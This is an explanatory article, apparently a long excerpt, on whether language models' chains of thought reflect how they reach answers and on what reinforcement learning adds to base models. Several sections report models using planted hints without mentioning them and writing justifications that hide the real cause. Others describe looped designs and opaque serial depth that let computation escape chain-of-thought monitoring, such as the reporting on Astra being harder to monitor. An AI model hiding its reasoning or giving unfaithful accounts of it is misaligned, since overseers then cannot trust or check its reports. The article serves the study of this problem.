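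These theorems concern what some choice of parameters could do as problems get longer without limit. They don't show that training will produce those parameters, or that a particular model needs its chain for a particular question, since 80 layers might in principle be enough to combine a million swaps in pairs.

Written steps complicate the claim that an ability was "latent" in a base model. Suppose a base model can update a row of items after one swap but can't combine 5,000 swaps in a single pass. With the same parameters, it fails if it must answer at once but succeeds if it writes down the row after every swap. The parameters contain the rule for a single swap, but the model carries out the long computation only as it writes. Training that only made the model write more would then let it solve new problems without teaching it any new step. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the reasoning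 model wrote about twice as many tokens per AIME problem as its base model, so part of its gain may have come from the extra length.

Each filler token gives the network another place to work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Unlike written steps, the blanks are the same whatever the network computes, so they can't carry a finished result back to the first layer. The modest gain Greenblatt measured with filler is compatible with this.

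### Tampering with the chain

The apple problem can illustrate the five usual tests.

| Test | Example | Expected result if the chain shows how the model got its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | Stop it before the first subtraction | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Insert an error | Change 23 − 20 = 3 to 23 − 20 = 4 | The answer changes from 9 to 10 |
| Paraphrase it | Write "three apples are left after lunch" | The answer stays the same |
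| Replace it with filler | Put a row of dots in its place | Accuracy falls to about the level of immediate answers |
| Plant a hint | Add "I think the answer is 7" to the question | If the answer switches to 7, the chain mentions the hint |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model that reads 23 − 20 = 4 may notice the mistake and still answer 9, which means it read the text carefully. If the experimenter cuts the chain after the first step, only 3 + 6 remains, and most models can add those in a single pass. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Planting a hint tests whether the chain is complete, since a model may use every step it writes and still leave out the hint that led it to those steps.

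In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36%.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic truncated models' chains of thought, inserted errors into them, paraphrased them and replaced them with filler. The answer depended heavily on the chain on some tasks but little on others. Filler did not reproduce the benefit of a real chain, and paraphrasing did not remove it, so the benefit came from what the steps meant. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains than smaller ones did,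 perhaps because they could already answer more of the questions without writing out steps.

Reasoning models still often leave out information they used to reach an answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model had used one. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

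METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied later in 2025 that a model needs no working to use a hint that gives the answer, so it has nothing to write down. When METR made hints that the models had to work out, they almost always did so in their chains. This fits the theory that a long calculation has to pass through the text if the network has too few layers to do it in one go. A chain of thought is therefore the best evidence of how a model reached its answer on problems it can't solve without one. On easy problems, the chain may contribute little to the answer.

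### Training on steps that mean nothing

Kambhampati's own group found some experimental support for his comparison of a chain of thought to mumbling. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm before each path. The trained networks sometimes wrote invalid search steps and then a correct path.

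Stechly and colleagues then replaced the steps in the training data with steps from unrelated mazes. The networks learned to find paths about as well as before, and did better on some kinds of maze they had not trained on. So a network can improve by learning to write steps that look like a search, even if it doesn't use them to search.

Irrelevant steps give a network more tokens to compute with, which may explain part of the benefit. There is no theoretical reason to think they could replace real steps in a task like the long series of swaps. A network trained on nonsense had to learn to work without meaningful steps, but a large model trained on sensible solutions may well have learned to use them. The experiment shows that intermediate tokens can be useful without meaning anything, but it doesn't show that the steps in ordinary reasoning models are meaningless.

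### What a reward for correct answers does to the chain

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it reinforces use of the chain of thought only where the chain helps the model answer correctly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how the chain changes as accuracy rises.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is an exact version of cutting the chain short. For a chain of $T$ tokens, they stop the model after each token $k$ and record $p_k$, the probability it then gives to its eventual answer. They compare each $p_k$ with the probability after the whole chain, $p_T$, and average the differences:

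$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the probability of the answer is 0.10 for the first half of the chain and 0.99 for the second half, CIR is about 0.25. If the probability is already 0.95 at the first token and reaches 0.99 only at the end, CIR is below 0.01, because the model already assigned the answer a high probability before it began to write.

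The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing. An average score near zero means that the chains contain hardly anything a reader could check.

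They applied RLVR to an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from the Reasoning Gym collection. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids.

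As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning version had ended with both measures below 0.15, the version without a chain finished about 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one measure was high, the reasoning version finished 18 points ahead. So on the tasks where both measures were low, RLVR had improved what the network does before it writes anything, and the chain contributed nothing to accuracy. The rising accuracy and the "thinking" text alone could easily have suggested that the model had learned to reason in writing.

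A small amount of imitation before RLVR changed the outcome. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. These are the approximate scores after the RLVR that followed:

| Examples imitated before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
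| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Sixty-four examples are few enough to suggest that the model could already carry out many of the steps but seldom wrote them down. But the examples came from a stronger model, so they may have taught it a method it lacked.

Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, without examples and with no loss of accuracy. It did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model initially had almost no success. SR still rose under a stricter version of the test, which also deleted any restatement of the question from the chain. But a model could earn a reward for CIR just by committing to an answer late in the chain, so a high CIR is weaker evidence that the written steps produce the answer in a model trained to have one.

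The main results come from a model with three billion parameters and from puzzles that it can often learn to solve in a single pass. Low CIR on counting bits is therefore little evidence about a large reasoning model that needs thousands of tokens for a proof. The control would work for larger models too, although training a second version without a chain would be expensive.

### Serial steps that nobody writes down

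The argument that long calculations must pass through the text depends on the network having a fixed, fairly small number of stages per token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, adds stages by sending a token's activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, for 44 stages. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 stages.

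In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that looping adds computational power that filler alone lacks. If the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer with enough filler can solve problems such as the long series of swaps. A looped model could therefore do some of the computation of a chain of thought without writing any text for researchers to cut, paraphrase or correct.

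On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth. A TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described this use as limited. Greenblatt worried mainly that developers would scale up the hidden computation until models reasoned almost entirely without text. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Fortune, 2026) reported that several OpenAI researchers had criticised the story and said OpenAI had limited looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.

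OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote publicly that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", without confirming or denying that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit the statement equally well.

If Pachocki's figure covers everything between one written token and the next, the added depth has a small effect compared with a chain of thought. Doubling the stages per token from 100 to 200 helps a long calculation much less than writing 10,000 tokens does. But some looped designs feed the results of late loops at one token into early loops at the next. Hidden computation can then build up along the whole response, even with few loops per token. In his statement, Pachocki does not specify which kind of depth he meant.

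OpenAI accepts that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor and better able to control what appears in its chain of thought. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but that this was not intentional. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives several causes other than looping, including better pretraining, which has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. If so, a new model may write a short chain only because it can do more of the problem in a single pass.

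*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers measure and publish a model's opaque serial depth, the longest path a computation can take without passing through something people can read. In models with public weights, this depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly. It depends on the network's design, so ordinary prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning don't change it. Post-training can teach a model to write more or to make better use of its existing steps of computation, but it cannot add steps between one token and the next.

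### What a chain can be evidence of

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other. A chain of thought can fit that description, but as Yu and colleagues point out, even a chain that is easy to check may have no causal link to the answer. A model trained on many worked solutions has learned what good solutions look like, so a tidy chain is not enough to show that the model reasoned.

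A misleading chain of thought is weak evidence that the model did not reason its way to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method of addition wrongly, but it had reached the right answer by combining two intermediate results. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it may have ignored the problem, or it may have solved the problem and used the hint to check its answer.

Combining two tests on a problem with many dependent steps gives better evidence. For example, a model might track a row of letters through a long series of swaps, writing out the updated row as it goes. In the first test, an experimenter exchanges two letters in one of the rows partway through, then lets the model continue. If the later rows and the final answer all change to match, the model is computing from what it wrote. In the second test, the model has to answer without writing any rows. If it also fails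 this test, it needed the rows to solve the problem.

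## Finding what changed between the base model and the reasoning model

Experiments on a single model can show how it reaches an answer, but researchers have to compare a reasoning model with its own base model to find out what post-training added. The most debated case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions, and presented the resulting model as having taught itself to reflect.

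### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek released the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version later that year. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. They used a short prompt to have the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags. Each training step applied GRPO to 32 questions with 16 responses each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

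The responses grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly rechecked its own work. On an equation with nested square roots, a version from partway through training wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. Guo and colleagues called this an aha moment for them too, because nobody had shown the model how to recheck its work. It is a weak example of successful reflection, because the model repeats the squaring it has already done and the printed solution breaks off before an answer.

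Their other evidence is a count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "however", which rose five- to sevenfold during training. But longer responses contain more of every word. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave both models 500 problems from the MATH set, and R1-Zero's correct responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the word count is per response, reflective words may make up no larger a share of the text than before.

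The frequency of "wait" on its own did change abruptly. The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of what looks like a sudden discovery.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

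Other teams had already found reflective phrases in the smaller base models that people used to imitate R1-Zero. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one replication in which self-reflection appeared at epoch 0, before any training, and another whose model corrected itself without ever mentioning an aha moment. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's own base model. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", followed by a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

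To count such cases, Liu and colleagues searched for a short list of phrases such as "double-check", asked a second model to judge the same responses, and accepted only cases that both methods flagged, because either method alone makes mistakes. For example, "increase $k$ and check again" describes a loop, not self-doubt. R1-Zero still reflected more often than its base model, so training increased the frequency of reflection.

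Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, looked for the origin of self-correction by putting deliberate errors into chains of thought and testing whether partly trained models could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model showed it on all six of their tasks after 4 trillion tokens of training. People correct themselves in forum posts and worked solutions, so a model could plausibly learn to do the same from predicting such text.

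Guo and colleagues add that some of the web pages DeepSeek collected for pretraining contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data. To rule out the influence of reasoning models, they also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the official instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning does not need a base model trained on o1's reasoning. Qwen2-Math-7B's original training data may still have included reflection written by people, though, and Guo and colleagues give no score for the base model.

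Finding reflection in a base model doesn't show that reflection improves its answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. A better test would be to change whether the model reflects and measure the effect on accuracy.

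Length is a poor sign of reflection too. GRPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, $|o_i|$, so every token gets a push proportional to

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the response's advantage. Suppose two wrong responses have the same negative advantage, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000. Each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, responses still grew at first but stopped lengthening once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. Some of the growth that people read as deeper thinking is therefore a side effect of the formula.

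### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If base models already have the useful habits, models with more of them should gain more from the same training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3 (25 × 4 − 3). Under identical reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B improved far more than Llama 3.2 3B.

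Researchers looked for four habits in Qwen and Llama: checking a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama largely did not. After Llama was trained to imitate examples of them, it matched or exceeded Qwen under reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits, so Llama had not simply learned the solutions. Continued pretraining on mathematical web text chosen for these habits also let Llama match Qwen's improvement.

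This is strong evidence that the habits helped, because the experimenters added them and observed the effect. It also complicates the claim that reasoning is already in the base model. Llama needed outside examples before reinforcement learning worked well, so reward alone did not produce the habits in that experiment.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary mathematical knowledge. They applied reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama 3.2 3B and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests.

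| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With extra pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With further pretraining on questions joined to answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The third version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest afterwards. A base model's score under one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question, but none of it with DeepSeek's prompt. A team that began training with that prompt would see a huge gain, much of which would only reverse the drop caused by the prompt.

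The base model's size also matters. In DeepSeek's early experiments, general-purpose base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their responses grew longer and more repetitive. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for a small size.

### Steering the base model at the right moments

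A base model could have the habits but seldom use them when they would help. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the ability to carry out a kind of reasoning step from the decision to use it. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

1. **Find the categories.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains of thought. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few items on a list, then reduced these averages to between 5 and 15 recurring patterns. Another language model named each pattern from example sentences.
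2. **Fit the steering vectors.** They fed the reasoning model's text to the base model and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. **Build a hybrid.** The base model solves new problems while the reasoning model reads along. Where they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they differ, the reasoning model's activations pick a category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

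The steering vector for "checking a result", say, should push the base model to check whatever it has just written, without containing the result of the check. Venhoff and colleagues then measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid made up:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

These are the results on MATH-500 for five of the nine pairs. Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained only with reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. QwQ was trained with imitation and reinforcement learning.

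| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average over two of the tests. The average over all three is about 8.5%. All three 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base model, so the difference among them must have arisen after pretraining.

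They interpret these results to mean that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs give some support to the claim about reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. This fell to 20–28% when the program chose the category at random, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when the vectors were replaced with random ones.

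The 76% average overstates the result for larger models. On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 49% to 60%. The baselines are also doubtful, because Qwen2.5-32B scored below Qwen2.5-7B on all three tests, which is unlikely to reflect its real ability. It probably lost some points through formatting errors or failing to stop, and steering may have fixed those problems without improving its reasoning.

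### What the hybrid borrows

The hybrid depends on the reasoning model, which runs at every token. The reasoning model determines where to intervene and which category to use, and the vectors and their strengths were fitted to reproduce its text. A good score therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps when another model controls their timing. It doesn't show that the base model could work out the timing itself, or that timing the steps is easier than carrying them out.

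Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse to pass on the answers, since the hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. This isn't convincing by itself, because choosing one of 15 categories conveys almost four bits. A hundred choices could therefore convey nearly 400 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only ten. A better argument is that a vector for "checking a result" is poorly suited to encoding digits, and nobody trained the base model to decode digits from it.

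The low recovery for distilled models is even weaker evidence because it is a negative result. Distillation may have created new mechanisms, or made changes that a single vector per category can't imitate. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models than for the smaller ones, which would make sense if large base models already have more of the mechanisms used in the teacher's solutions.

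### Replacing one token in twenty-five

The effects of steering can be hard to interpret. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the generated text instead. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version the same unfinished response and compared each model's most likely next token. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual. Otherwise, they inserted the trained model's most likely token.

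In one response, the base model would have moved on after writing 404 + 405 = 809, but the program used the trained model's choice, "Wait", instead. The base model then continued by checking for double counting. The program made such replacements at only about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, they recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The power sampling described earlier, which doesn't use the trained model, recovered none of it.

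These responses all began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the opening from the effect of the later replacements.

| What the base model received | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.23% |
| "Alright", then its own favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% |
| The trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.44% |
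| *The trained model by itself* | 19.32% |

Adding the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Like random rewards, the word contains no mathematics, so it can only have brought out an ability the base model already had. Perhaps careful solutions in the pretraining data often start with "Alright", so the word makes the model more likely to continue in that style. Also adding "I" made the result slightly worse.

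The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Only stopping the base model from sampling at those positions, as in the third row, gave less than a third of that gain. So most of the gain came from the particular tokens the trained model chose.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses, such as "Wait", made up only about 2%, even though the trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times.

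Inserting reflective words by rule hurt the base model's accuracy. Forcing "Wait" whenever the model began a new section after a formula lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong. A "Wait" at the wrong moment can interrupt a solution that was going well. Inserting the words is also a better test of reflection's effect than comparing responses that happen to contain reflection with those that don't, because the experimenters changed the reflection themselves.

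### More accurate without becoming less varied

With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Zhang and colleagues also tried generating 92% of responses entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model. This matched the combined system's accuracy on the first attempt but solved only 61.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, so the combined system's gain came from mixing the models within each response.

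The trained model's token choices, combined with the base model's variety, helped the base model solve more problems than the trained model could. This bears on the pass@k dispute, where the trained model's failure to stay ahead at large $k$ had looked like evidence that its training added only reliability. Some of that failure may instead come from repeating the same approaches.

The combined system's advantage is less certain than it appears. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Blind guessing would also find 23% of AIME answers in 256 attempts, and the combined system would get more lucky hits than the trained model because its final answers were more varied. Nobody checked whether the extra solutions were valid. The system also runs two models at every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean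 equal computation.

### Few decisions, or the skill itself?

Zhang and colleagues' result supports two opposite readings. The first is that the base model could already do the mathematics. It wrote 96% of the text, and only about five of the replacements in each successful response were numbers, so it did most of the calculating. Reinforcement learning changed a small share of its choices, and a single harmless word recovered a third of the gain.

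On the second reading, those choices are the skill. The base model is like a driver in an unfamiliar city who knows how to drive and does nearly all the driving, and the trained model is like a passenger who knows the way and says when to turn. The choices are also numerous. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, and four per cent of that is about 250 choices per response, each made with the whole solution so far as input.

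In a further experiment, a classifier given only the base model's confidence could identify the places where the two models' predictions differed most. Given one such place and one ordinary one, it would rank them correctly about 97% to 98% of the time. So the base model's uncertainty already marks where a choice matters, but the model doesn't reliably favor the right token there.

For this model, that supports the second reading more strongly than the claim about learning "when" to reason would suggest. If timing were the whole difference, a rule applied at the right places should have worked better than the base model's own top choices did. Still, the base model solved as many problems as the trained one when it had 256 attempts, so it must sometimes make good enough choices. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's choices at uncertain points while adding very little new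 mathematics.

Neither the hybrid nor the replacement test can show where in the trained network that judgement happens, so it could come from a new mechanism for evaluating partial solutions or from heavier use of one the base model already had.

### Twenty-nine worked examples

If a model already has an ability, very little training should be needed to bring it out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The same method improved the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models only slightly or made them worse, even though they got better at predicting such text.

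Twenty-nine examples can cover only a tiny part of competition mathematics, so the large model must have known most of the mathematics already. The examples probably showed it how to keep going, try alternatives and check its work. Still, they were not negligible. If they were as long as the average mathematics example in DeepSeek's own training set, about 6,100 tokens, they totaled about 177,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. They also came from a stronger model, so they could have contained methods the large model lacked.

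The change to the network can be very small too. A rank-1 adapter leaves a layer's table of weights, $W$, as it is and adds the product of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$W'=W+b\,a^{\top}$$

For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. For each table, the adapter can only measure how strongly the input points in the direction $a$ and add that much of $b$ to the output. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained such an adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73% to 90% of the performance that training all the parameters gave. An adapter this small is unlikely to contain a whole new method of reasoning. It more plausibly redirects computations that the model could already perform.

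Both experiments used instruction-tuned models, so they can't show how much of this readiness to reason at length came from pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

Small models can learn from DeepSeek-R1 if they get enough examples. After imitating about 800,000 of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5-32B in both cases. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps.

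| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did best on every test, by the widest margin on AIME. This fits the distilled model's lead over its base model in the pass@k comparison. It also fits the steering experiment, if the low recovery there is a sign of new mechanisms.

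The two methods treat unlikely tokens very differently. Suppose the best next token has probability $p$ under the model. Each time it appears in a teacher's solution, imitation raises the token's score, the number that the network turns into a probability, by an amount proportional to the first expression below. Reinforcement learning can reward the token only when the model happens to write it, so its average effect is proportional to the second, where $A$ is the advantage and other tokens have an advantage of zero:

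$$\text{imitation: }\;1-p\qquad\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: }\;p\,(1-p)\,A$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and $A$ is 1, imitation pushes about a thousand times as hard as reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore move a model towards steps it would almost never have generated, whereas reinforcement learning has to raise $p$ gradually over many updates.

Model size and the number of examples complicate the contrast. Training a large model to imitate 29 examples looks like elicitation, while training a small model to imitate 800,000 looks much more like teaching. A claim that a model "learned reasoning by distillation" could refer to either case.

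Distillation also requires a trained teacher. DeepSeek-R1's abilities came from reinforcement learning, with some imitation learning, on a base model with 671 billion parameters. A mechanism that is new to a 7-billion-parameter student may already have been in the teacher's base model.

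## Training models on known data to see whether new procedures form

Comparing a reasoning model with its base model can show what changed, but not whether the new behaviour already appeared in the base model's training data. For most released models, only the developer can check this. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open research on RLVR starts from models with public weights but undisclosed pretraining and mid-training data. Olmo 3 is an exception, and for their own RLVR runs they removed problems that overlapped with the earlier data. But it is much easier to find copied problems in trillions of tokens than to find every text that demonstrates a method.

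Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data that a program generates. They know every example in the training data and can often check each step the model writes. The setup is less realistic, because the tasks are artificial and the models are trained on nothing else.

### A puzzle made of rewriting rules

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026, revised November) describes an experiment of this kind that uses an invented alphabet of 20 letters and rules for replacing a letter with a string. Three of the rules are a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction. No two rules produce the same string, so "nd" can only contract to "q".

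They pretrained a 12-layer network on random chains of expansions and contractions. The chains had no goal, and each step applied exactly one rule. The later task was to undo a series of expansions. Given "ndiq", for example, the model has to get back to "a":

1. Contract "nd" to "q", which gives "qiq".
2. Contract "iq" to "s", which gives "qs".
3. Contract "qs" to "a".

For each step, the model writes the whole string before the change, the rule, and the whole string after the change. It can write at most 256 tokens, which is too few for the ordinary solution to longer problems. That solution fits at level 1, is one step too long at level 2, and runs over by one more step at each level up to level 5.

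The reward is 1 if the output has the right format and ends in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The format check tests whether each step starts from the string where the last one ended, but not whether the step follows the rules. A model can therefore earn the reward with an invented rule. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the prompt shows the target letter. If it does, the model could write a step that goes straight to that letter, which makes the check on its steps especially important.

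Because they know all the rules, Abdulsalam and colleagues can sort every contraction into one of four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | nd → q | It applies one rule |
| Macro | qiq → a | It does two contractions that depend on each other in one step |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | It does two independent contractions at once |
| Spurious | qiq → b | No series of contractions leads there |

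The pretraining data contained no macro or parallel contractions.

### What the pretrained model could not reach

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved these shares of 16 test problems at each level:

| Level | Ordinary solution | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | One step too long | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | Two steps too long | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
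| 4 | Three steps too long | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Four steps too long | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abdulsalam and colleagues describe all 80 problems as over budget and report that the pretrained model solved 14 of them (17.5%) after 1,024 attempts. By their own definition, though, the level 1 problems fit the budget, and ten of the 14 solved problems were at that level. The model solved four of the 64 problems that were over budget.

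After training with GRPO, the model reliably solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. The pretrained model had failed all 16,384 attempts at each of those two levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 0.02%. At that rate, it would solve a problem within 16 attempts about 0.3% of the time. This is a much larger change than making a fairly common success more frequent.

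However, the problems are hard because of the token limit. With 400 tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them by ordinary steps. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning produced a shorter procedure, but not that it taught the model to solve problems for which it had no method.

### From single steps to shortcuts

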